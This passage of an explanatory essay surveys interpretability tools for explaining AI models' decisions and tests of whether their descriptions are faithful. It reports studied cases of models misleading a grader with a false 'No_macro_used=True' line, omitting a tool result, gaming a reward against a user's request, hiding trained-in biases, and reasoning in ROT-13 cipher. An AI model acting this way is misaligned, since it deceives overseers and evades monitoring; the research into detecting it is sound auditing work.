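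The lens reads only a small part of the model's activity, never more than 10% of the variation in an activation. The model relies on that part for some tasks but not others. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the part the lens reads. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model used the passage's language in all three tasks, but in the last one it did so by a route that the swap did not affect.

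If an applicant's address lowered her chances by such an automatic route, the lens might show nothing, so an empty reading is weak evidence that a consideration played no part. The lens also gives only single tokens in no particular order, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on a model, appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to score longer phrases. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers could not interpret some of the lists from later layers either. In an invited commentary, Neel Nanda reports reproducing some of the findings on an open model.

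### Training a model to report on itself

All the readers described so far are outside the model's ordinary operation. Training a model to report on its own internals when asked would be simpler. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this with quantities they could check exactly, such as the output of one neuron on one word. Most of their experiments on neurons used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model.

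Tang and colleagues first trained the model by showing it texts together with the neuron's correct values. Its reports on new texts correlated well with the true values. Then they set the neuron to a different value while the model was running and asked again. For most positions in the network, the reports were no longer related to the neuron's value. The model had learned to guess the value from the surrounding text. They call this causal bypass. The bank clerk's explanation has the same fault, because the income he cites is real but did not lead him to refuse.

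To address this, they also change the value during training and reward the model for reporting the changed value. The model then can't infer the value from the text, so it has to use the neuron. This removed most of the bypass and made the reports somewhat better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it didn't carry over to neurons or layers left out of training. When the researchers tried SAE features, referring to each by its written label, the reports on new features looked accurate, but not when the researchers intervened on the features.

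This is a long way from a model that can explain why it refused a loan, although Tang and colleagues mention loan applications as an eventual use. A model can report accurately on ordinary cases by guessing, so only changing its internal state shows whether its self-reports depend on that state. The same check would be useful for activation oracles, which can also guess from the wording of a question.

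### Choosing a reader

The right reader depends mostly on how much the investigator already suspects:

| What the investigator has | Reader to start with | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| A concept and many labelled examples | Probe | Try it on cases unlike the examples |
| A concept with a one-word name, but no examples | Jacobian lens | Swap the word for another and see whether the output follows |
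| A specific question that needs a sentence | Activation oracle | Reword the question, and include cases with known answers |
| A strange output and no idea why | NLA | Look for themes that recur across tokens, then change the prompt |
| Two versions of a model, before and after further training | NLA or oracle, applied to the difference between their activations | Test the behaviour that the text describes |

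Explaining the loan refusal would probably take more than one of these methods. An NLA produces hundreds of words for every token it reads, which makes it slow on a long application, while the Jacobian lens needs only one multiplication per layer. An investigator could run the lens over the whole form, find the tokens where its output includes words such as "risk" or "crime", and use the NLA on those. If the descriptions kept mentioning the applicant's neighbourhood, she could change only the address and see whether the recommendation changed. This test needs no access to the model's internals, but without the descriptions she might not have known which entry to change.

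A bank could do this only with a model whose activations it can record. If it uses a commercial model on the developer's servers, it has to rely on the developer. With an open model it may not need to train its own reader, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released NLAs for several. The bank would probably have trained its copy further on its own cases, but Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an NLA still works on a lightly retrained version of the model it was trained on. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tried.

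They also applied NLAs to the difference between a retrained model's activations and the original's, and this recovered the secret word for most of the models trained to hide one. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle similarly detected from such differences that a model had been trained on risky financial advice, even when the prompt was about something else. This is the most promising way to use these tools to explain a whole model, because the difference reflects what the training changed and not just what one prompt contains. It requires a copy of the model from before the training. Without one, an investigator has to read many separate cases and count how often the same consideration appears, and the count will miss any consideration that the NLA or oracle can't put into words.

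## Checking whether a translation is true

All the readers described so far write fluent text whether or not it is true. People do this too. Šekrst and Geld recall a 2005 experiment in which psychologists asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The psychologists knew these reasons were false because they had recorded the original choice.

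An auditor who reads a description of an activation rarely has a record to check it against. In one training task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was not allowed to use macros, but it used one and put "No_macro_used=True" in its script. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. The transcript shows the macro and the line, but it can't establish why the model wrote the line.

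### What a good reconstruction proves

It is tempting to think that if an NLA can rebuild an activation closely from its own description, the description must be right. Šekrst and Geld argue that this doesn't follow:

1. Training rewards a description only for helping the reconstructor rebuild the activation.
2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only has to know which activation it is.
3. A description can make that clear while leaving out what the activation does in the model's computation, or getting it wrong.
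4. A good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a description is right about what the activation does.

Their example is a description with two parts. The first is that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the list of words alone, deleting the second part doesn't lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt activation, so a false claim can score as well as a true one.

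When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, the rebuilt activation changed enough to alter the model's answers, so words about what a state means affect the reconstruction. They also found that deleting a single true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

Šekrst and Geld accept both findings. But they point out that in the reward case, the support for the description came from the model's changed answers, not from the reconstruction score. The deleted claims were all about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing. Deleting a false claim on the right topic also lowered the score more than deleting an unrelated one, as expected if the score measures closeness rather than truth.

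The reply therefore defends NLAs as a source of ideas, but it doesn't make the reconstruction score a test of truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never claimed it was one, and they backed up each case study with a separate method. Anthropic's announcement, subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", was less careful. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads such coverage will treat a description as testimony, or the lack of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

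They also object that separate checks are missing where auditors most need them, for hidden aims and for a model's awareness of being tested. This seems too strong, because they suggest a check that works on any model whose activations one can change. The auditor edits the claim and steers the model with the result, as in the rhyme experiment. This check doesn't require a record of the model's real aim.

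*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests the argument on one released NLA, for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Its author used the reconstructor as a judge. It turned each candidate description $c$ back into an activation, and the score was the similarity to the real activation $h$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(AR(c),\, h)$$

The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. The next test compared it with near-copies in which another model had altered a single claim (for instance, "trademark" might become "copyright"). It beat these only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result is compatible with chance.

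The experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true. Some originals were probably also wrong on the altered point, and in those cases even a perfect judge would have had no basis for choosing between the two versions. The altered claims were all about the conversation itself, so the test doesn't show how well the reconstructor would recognise a false claim about the model's plans.

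### Checking the claims against the text

The easiest check is to compare a description's claims about the input with the input itself. Checking each claim separately makes sense because a description can be right in general but wrong on the point that matters. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does this when it judges whether explanations are faithful.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the NLA's claims that could be checked against the text and judge whether they were true. Claims about themes, such as "this concerns records of the Joseon dynasty", were true more often than claims about specific details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the text didn't mention.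 A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models. One judge model split each description into individual claims and compared them with the source text. Another received only the description and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

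| Model that the NLA reads | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support | Share of the description they take up | Real continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

The descriptions nearly always identify the text, though most of their claims lack support in it. In one example, the source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three different real names, all wrong, but a reader would still learn correctly that the text was revealing somebody's real name.

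The percentages probably overstate how much is false. A correct claim about what the model was going to write next isn't in the source text, so the judge may have counted it as unsupported. More worryingly, when Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. The rate stayed flat in Anthropic's models, though the two teams used different models and judges. Neither team found that better reconstruction led to fewer false claims.

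Developers can train for accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) took NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had finished 500 rounds of training and added 50 more, with a judge model rewarding verifiably true claims and penalising verifiably false ones. The descriptions became much more accurate about the text. When Bazzani and Mossing used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since vague claims are rarely false.

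Training of this kind can also make the false claims auditors catch a worse guide to how many they miss. Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for the rest. If 40% of an NLA's claims about the text are false, the auditor should assume that at least 40% of its claims about the model's purposes are too. This is a rule of caution, as nobody has measured the error rate for claims about purposes. It would stop working for an NLA that had learned to be accurate only where a judge could check.

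### Repetition and rewording

A claim that appears at several tokens deserves more trust than one that appears once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had also appeared at the earlier ones. The recurring claims were more likely to be true. But the ten descriptions are not independent, because the same verbalizer wrote them all and neighbouring activations have much in common. Any habit the verbalizer picked up in training will also recur. To catch such habits, an auditor should also check whether the claim appears in descriptions of unrelated texts.

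Rewording a description tests whether the verbalizer and reconstructor have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one when they paraphrased and translated descriptions. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, having another model rewrite a description moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% of the way towards the one rebuilt from a different conversation's description. These results suggest that the words carry roughly their ordinary meanings, but a false sentence can pass the test as easily as a true one.

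Removing contradictions from a description, however, lowered the reconstruction score considerably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this, because the edit removes information. Someone who tidies up a description before putting it in an audit report may therefore delete parts that the reconstructor used.

### Comparing with a null model

Another way to test a method is to apply it where there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the parameters with random numbers that had the same average and spread, so that the resulting networks had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on both the original and randomized models, had a language model label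 a sample of 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by whether a model could use them to tell correctly marked examples from wrongly marked ones.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the random networks scored lower. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that used the trained network but gave every token a new list of random numbers each time it occurred. The labels from this control scored close to chance.

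The control helps explain the result. Even in a random network, the word "extra" normally starts from the same list of numbers wherever it appears, so its activations resemble one another. This lets an SAE learn an "extra" feature. The feature is real and its label is correct, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues confirmed that the random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. They measured this with entropy, which is zero for a feature that responds only to "extra" and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four different words. In the trained networks, the entropy rose from layer to layer. A good label for a late-layer feature that responds to many different words is therefore better evidence that the network learned something than the score alone.

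For methods that write sentences, the corresponding comparison is with a model that reads only the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on common tests, a language model given only the text did as well as or better than methods that turn activations into words. Such a method might therefore work out roughly what the text said from the activations and then comment on it, as any reader could. Its comments might be true without giving any information about the model under study.

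Bazzani and Mossing looked for cases in which activations offer more than the text. They had Qwen3-8B estimate the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. So the descriptions brought out information that the model had but couldn't state when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. Before an auditor credits an NLA with a discovery, it is worth asking the strongest model available what it can infer from the transcript.

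### The rigged calculator

The case of Opus 4.6 and the rigged tool shows what these checks can settle. The tool returned 492, but the model reported its own answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's result. The system prompt said the user could not see the tool's output, but it also told the model to report results accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated because automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool results.

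The NLA descriptions left open whether the model relied on an answer it had worked out beforehand or was deceiving the user. The text can confirm the two numbers, but neither explanation. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the answer token, which counts against that explanation because a plan to deceive should have shown up earlier.

The attribution graph supports the first explanation. Besides the early "ends in 91" features, it showed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The model drew on both when it wrote its answer, but more on its own earlier result. This is good support because the graph could easily have come out otherwise, for example with no trace of 491 before the tool call.

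The graph estimates these contributions from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to very small changes. A more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and see whether the model then reports 492. Running the same question with a tool that returns the correct answer would also help. If the descriptions still mentioned deception at the final token, the verbalizer would be adding the word whether or not there was any deception.

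Even with these tests, the account would explain why the model wrote 491 and not 492, but not why it didn't mention the disagreement, which is probably what a user would want to know. The descriptions suggest that the model registered the disagreement as it answered. The graph doesn't test that, and even if the model did register the disagreement, that wouldn't explain why it left it out of the answer.

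### Changing the state

Interventions give stronger evidence than any of the checks so far, because an explanation's prediction of what happens when a state changes can turn out to be wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows that a model may depend little on a feature with a convincing label. It tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". An SAE produced fifteen features that each responded strongly to one name. Removing one reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7, from its usual 3.7. With all fifteen removed, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. The features that responded most exclusively to one name tended to affect the model's answer less.

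This study was done by one independent researcher and covers one task in a small model. But a label such as "Mary" on one of these features would pass every check easier than removing the feature, because the label fits the text and the feature is active, even though the model can still do the task without it. Removing a feature can also wrongly suggest that it doesn't matter, since removing one of two sufficient causes changes little.

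With an NLA, a researcher can run such a test by editing a sentence. In one such experiment, a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers such as 42 to a user who had asked for an odd one. Without the code, the model always gave an odd number, and changing the size of the reward could greatly change the share of even answers.

According to the NLA descriptions, the model knew even numbers earned a reward, suspected a safety test and was weighing both kinds of answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked the token that closed the line of code, where the reward showed up most clearly. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of that token, turned each edit into a steering direction as in the rhyme experiment, and steered the model with the average. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. Steering made odd answers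 more common than a random push did, and every answer was still a number. They take this as evidence that the NLA had captured what the model believed about the situation before choosing a number.

Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. The edited description includes the information that even numbers are penalised, so the push may simply give the model this information, as if it had been in the prompt. The result would then show that the state at that token affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. They make a similar point about awareness of being tested. The measured rate fell when researchers made prompts more realistic, but it would also have fallen if the state represented artificial-looking prompts instead.

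Removing the code from the prompt brings back odd numbers, so the reward made the difference. That explains fairly well why the model answered 42, whether it believed in the reward or just responded to the instruction. To find out whether the model looks out for graders in general, we would need to know which of these happened, and this experiment can't show that. The control, a random push, is also weak. Yavuz's capital-city neurons outperformed random neurons even though they had nothing to do with particular cities. An equally large edit to an unrelated claim in the same descriptions would be a better control.

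### A model whose aim is known

Researchers can make up for the missing record by setting up cases where they know the answer. In a small test, Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had misled it. A judge then had to determine this from the NLA's description alone.

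The judge's results improved early in the NLA's training and then levelled off, and neither longer training nor any change to the method helped. On some other tests, such as naming a technique behind a mathematics answer, the NLAs got worse with long training while their reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a 2026 study led by Adam Karvonen in which NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. If that holds up, an NLA can suggest a consideration, but finding out whether it made a difference requires running the model again.

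The largest test of this kind used the Claude 3.5 Haiku variant that recommended chocolate for soup. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the automatic judges used in training. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to uncover this. The agent could talk to the model, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the model's training data. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, and listing odd habits, such as chocolate in recipes, was not enough.

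With an NLA, the agent sometimes succeeded without any training data. In a typical successful run, it got the model to show one of its odd habits, read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, and found the habit labelled as a known bias of the judges. SAEs didn't reliably help, whichever tools the agent had. They had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a post on a personal blog, reports success rates of 12 to 15% with an NLA and under 3% without one.

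The agent with an NLA still failed in at least 85% of its runs, so an audit like this that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. The NLA also didn't help the agent find significantly more of the odd habits. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it found the fictional study almost immediately by looking for phrases like "reward model", and the NLA was close to a distraction.

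Success depended heavily on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for the judges' biases. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through, as the other Claude NLAs did, often mentioned particular biases but never the idea behind them. The researchers knew where to look because of the earlier research, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't, and would have to train NLAs at several layers. Bazzani and Mossing's improved version reads many layers at once, which may ease this problem.

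The verbalizer may also have drawn the idea of a known bias from its own parameters instead of the activation. It started as a copy of the model under audit, so its parameters contained the fictional study, and it could have added "known bias" to any description of a chocolate recipe. The layer result makes this less likely. The verbalizers for the later layer presumably started with the same information, but their descriptions didn't include the idea, so the activation's contents must have made some difference.

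### When to reject an account

An auditor should not rely on an account of a model's reasons, however well it reads, if:

- it states a purpose, such as misleading a grader, and the only support is the description itself or its reconstruction score;
- the crucial claim appears at a single token and no other method backs it up;
- the conclusion depends on a name, number or quotation that the input doesn't contain;
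- the method gives much the same account for an unrelated text, for a network with random parameters, or for a rerun without the supposed cause;
- removing or reversing the stated consideration leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and no evidence of a second route explains why;
- someone chose the layer, the tokens or the wording of the question after seeing which choice gave the expected answer.

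## Concepts for which people have no word

Each of these checks needs a sentence to test, but training doesn't limit a network to concepts that people have already put into sentences. A concept inside a network may have a name, such as "Texas", or it may take a phrase to describe. It may also be one that people lack but can learn, or one that nobody can yet state. An investigator who finds a concept of this last kind can't tell at first whether it is hard to describe or impossible.

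### Names and phrases

Some networks learn human concepts without training on examples of how people use them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that during training the network developed internal representations that closely match many concepts used by human players.

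Even when a concept has a name, the name can be too coarse to describe what a network is doing. In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata calls "deception" a useful first frame, but he expects the neurons that contribute to deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that matters for safety. An auditor who searches for "deception" and finds it may still not know which kind it is.

Other concepts take a phrase to describe. One neuron Cammarata describes responds to the feeling of having been right when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for this feeling, but readers understand it at once. His description is seventeen words long, close to the limit of twenty in the labelling instructions on Neuronpedia. He reports that neurons for feelings and social cues of this kind are among the most common his team has found.

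He advises describing a neuron without listing nouns. InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect one pose, whether the object is a car, a dog or something else, and to his knowledge nobody had noticed them. They look like jumbles if they are described as "cars and dogs". He concludes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". That is probably true of many neurons, though a phrase, like the label "made in Italy", still has to hold up on new cases.

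### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

The best evidence that people can learn a concept from a network comes from chess. AlphaZero plays far better than any human, so its network may contain ideas that human players lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

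They used the way AlphaZero chooses moves. Its search explores many continuations from a position, prefers one and leaves behind others that it rated lower. If an idea motivates the preferred line, the activations along that line should contain more of it. The researchers therefore looked for a direction $v$ that satisfies

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

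$z_t^{+}$ is the activation $t$ moves into the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same depth of an inferior line, and $T$ is the length of the line. Minimizing $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, sets most of those numbers to zero. In practice the two sides of the inequality must also differ by some margin, because otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy it. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they used positions on which two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

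Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether each direction could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the idea. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they then kept only the directions that patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original ones.

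One surviving idea shows why these concepts are hard to name. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they don't usually combine them like this. A second puzzle for the same idea looks quite different, and the researchers admit that the link isn't obvious. They describe another idea as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that any such label oversimplifies.

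The researchers therefore taught the concepts by example. The four players, all current or former world champions, each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles built on the same ideas. Nobody told the players what the ideas were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
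| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 13 results with this pattern of gains and losses can't have a standard error much below 0.3. Even with an error of 0.3, the gain would be more than two and a half times as large as the error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

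It is less clear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's answers may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves, though they think such experienced players are less prone to this. A student network learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions chosen to teach an idea, but the researchers made no such comparison with the grandmasters. The student taught with an idea's positions also improved on random ones, so some of what these puzzles teach is probably general.

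The chess players' scores suggest that people can learn a concept before anyone has named it. A bank could similarly show a loan officer applications that strongly activate an unnamed feature, then test whether she can pick out new ones. The test is easier in chess, where AlphaZero's move serves as the right answer.

### Structure that lies on a curve

Labelling a feature normally means assuming that it is one direction, along which a concept is more or less present. In 2026 Goodfire published a series of studies of concepts that don't fit this assumption. *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, summarises them. Balsam was also launching a product in the episode, so these are a company's claims about its own research.

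His main example is the days of the week, which models arrange on a wheel. In an idealised version, day $k$, counting Monday as 0, sits at

$$\left(\cos \tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, so that adding three days means rotating by three-sevenths of a turn, whichever day one starts from. A sparse autoencoder that allows each feature only one direction could produce seven correctly labeled features without showing that Sunday comes just before Monday. Transcoders lose the structure of the helix on which models represent numbers in much the same way.

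The shape also matters for steering. If a researcher pushes the activation in a straight line from Monday to Friday, the halfway point is near the centre of the wheel, at about 22% of the radius, where there is no day. Balsam thinks this explains why visitors to Goodfire's retired steering demonstration found that a small push did nothing and a large one produced gibberish. A push that follows the curve passes through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. He says following the curve also let Goodfire control the number of blades in a propeller-shaped part of a protein that a model was designing.

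Goodfire looks for such shapes with a variant of the sparse autoencoder that gives each feature a small group of numbers instead of one. In image models, one region of a rabbit feature represents the ears and another the face. For a film of a walking wolf, the activation within the group shifts as the wolf moves. Balsam takes this to mean that the model tracks the wolf, its parts and its position in space together.

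A plot beside the film captures that movement, though no sentence does, and an equation describes the week. An investigator can therefore often translate curved structure into something other than words. She can't do this when she sees the curve but doesn't know what changes along it.

### Triggers that a probe finds and the model cannot name

A probe can also detect a concept that people have no word for. Suppose a bank's model approves nearly every application that contains an odd combination of entries. Researchers who have noticed the strange approvals, but not the combination, could train a probe on those cases, and it might then flag such applications before the model answers. But the probe consists of a few thousand weights, with no description of what they detect. If asked why it approved one of these applications, the model might cite the applicant's income instead.

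The model's failure to mention the trigger is weak evidence about whether the trigger has a name, because using a state and reporting it are separate abilities. In Anthropic's Spanish experiment, Sonnet 4.5 named the wrong language but continued the passage in the right one. The two abilities were also separate in work by Cameron Berg, a researcher whom Cognitive Revolution mentions. He found that models apparently can't tell whether somebody has injected a concept into their activations, yet can accurately say which concept it was.

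An investigator can search for the trigger without the model's help. She can collect the applications that the probe scores highest, look for what they share, and alter one entry at a time. The trigger may be ordinary, such as a postcode together with a blank field.

### Reasoning in a cipher

A model could also write out its reasoning in a form that people can't read. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that GPT-5's reasoning contained harmless words such as "marinade" for no clear reason. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (December 2025) built an extreme version of the problem and tried to recover the reasoning from activations.

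Researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter open reasoning model to reason in ROT-13 and answer in English. ROT-13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further on in the alphabet, so that "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The training data was the model's own responses to about 85,500 prompts, with the reasoning put into ROT-13. The researchers then tested the model on 50 questions that each needed two intermediate steps, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The encoded reasoning contained the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

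Fang and Marks decoded the reasoning without using the cipher. They applied the logit lens to the activation at each token, which gave a rough string of English words, and dropped the repeats. A small language model turned the string into a readable paragraph, and a larger one graded how well the paragraph matched the true reasoning. Readings from around layer 58 matched best. Keeping only the words that the lens scored highly improved the result further, and they report recovering much of the full reasoning.

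"No key" needs a qualification, because they picked layer 58 as the best by comparing its readings with the known English. Someone without the key would have to try many layers and keep the one that gave sensible text, which would probably work here.

The result suggests that a model can write something unreadable while its middle layers stay close to English. Earlier studies found a similar pattern in multilingual models, whose middle layers seem to rely on the dominant language. But the test favoured this outcome. The training examples were the model's own English reasoning with the letters changed, and the training method changed the parameters only slightly, so the easiest solution was to keep the existing computation and add a conversion near the end. Fang and Marks point out that a code that arose during reinforcement learning might not map onto English word by word, and that the model's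 activations might drift further from English.

The logit lens returns only entries from the model's vocabulary. If an activation held a concept with no word, the lens would return the nearest words or noise, so it can't show how much of a model's internal activity is impossible to put into words. NLAs have a related bias, because their warm start trains them to write the way another language model summarises text.

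### Describing a model by its beliefs and goals

Translating every concept into words would still not give a reason. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a network in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The network might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole statement is not enough either, because a system may hold it as a belief, a goal or a supposition. If a loan model represents "people from this group are often refused loans", it may be recording a fact or pursuing that outcome as a goal, and an auditor has to know which.

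Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, therefore proposes that researchers describe AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting, towards statements that can be true or false. His long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of these attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. An extended log would link each entry to the earlier ones that led to it, which comes close to recording Davidson's primary reasons.

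Chalmers draws on two ideas about what determines the content of a state. One is the information the state carries, which probes detect, and the other is how the system uses the state, which steering tests. Philosophers increasingly combine the two because each has gaps. Chalmers also finds gaps in the existing tools. Probes need a statement chosen in advance, and sparse autoencoders mostly yield concepts rather than statements. He discusses one method that joins concepts into statements, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but only in a small artificial world. NLAs, which didn't exist when he wrote, produce whole sentences, including some about a model's goals, but with the errors that Lek and colleagues counted.

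Chalmers also allows that there may be statements that cannot be expressed in either our language or the system's own, and says that a log may need new notation to capture them, even if imperfectly. For perception he mentions a mathematical specification, and the formula for the weekly wheel is a small example of one.

One objection to explaining a model by its beliefs and goals is that people use these concepts to explain one another, so they may suit the reader better than the machine. Many combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same behaviour. A loan model that refuses everybody from one district might aim to avoid bad debts and represent the district as risky, or it might aim to keep those people out. Someone who must record an explanation in a log will pick one, and the choice may reflect their own habits. The evidence for such explanations is also disputed. Friedman and Duede (2026)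 argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which match a model's internals to everyday psychological categories are too fragile to answer the questions people care about, and that researchers should work from behaviour.

Chalmers accepts that words such as "belief" are crude. He would let researchers replace them with more precise categories that apply even to a thermostat and don't imply a mind. He argues that such descriptions give reasons, which a list of computations doesn't, and that people can understand them. He doesn't claim that they are the only good explanations or the best predictors.

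Experiments can answer part of the objection. Strong evidence that people in the district repay their loans should change the loan model's answer if its purpose is to avoid bad debts, but should make little difference if its purpose is to keep those people out. Some ambiguity will remain, as it did in the even-number experiment. When two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every test, the choice between them depends more on the reader's vocabulary than on the model. An auditor can then use either description, provided she lists the predictions it rests on.

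### Untranslated or untranslatable

Failing to describe a feature is weak evidence that no description exists. In another passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata recalls seeing the cat-and-car neuron's images hundreds of times before he asked what one thing they might share. The V shape then seemed obvious almost at once.

A researcher who thinks she has found a concept that people have no word for would have to show that it exists before trying to describe it. The same direction in the network's internal activity should turn up when she repeats the search from different random starting values, and changing that direction should alter the model's behaviour consistently on new inputs. Otherwise, what she describes may be a by-product of her tool.

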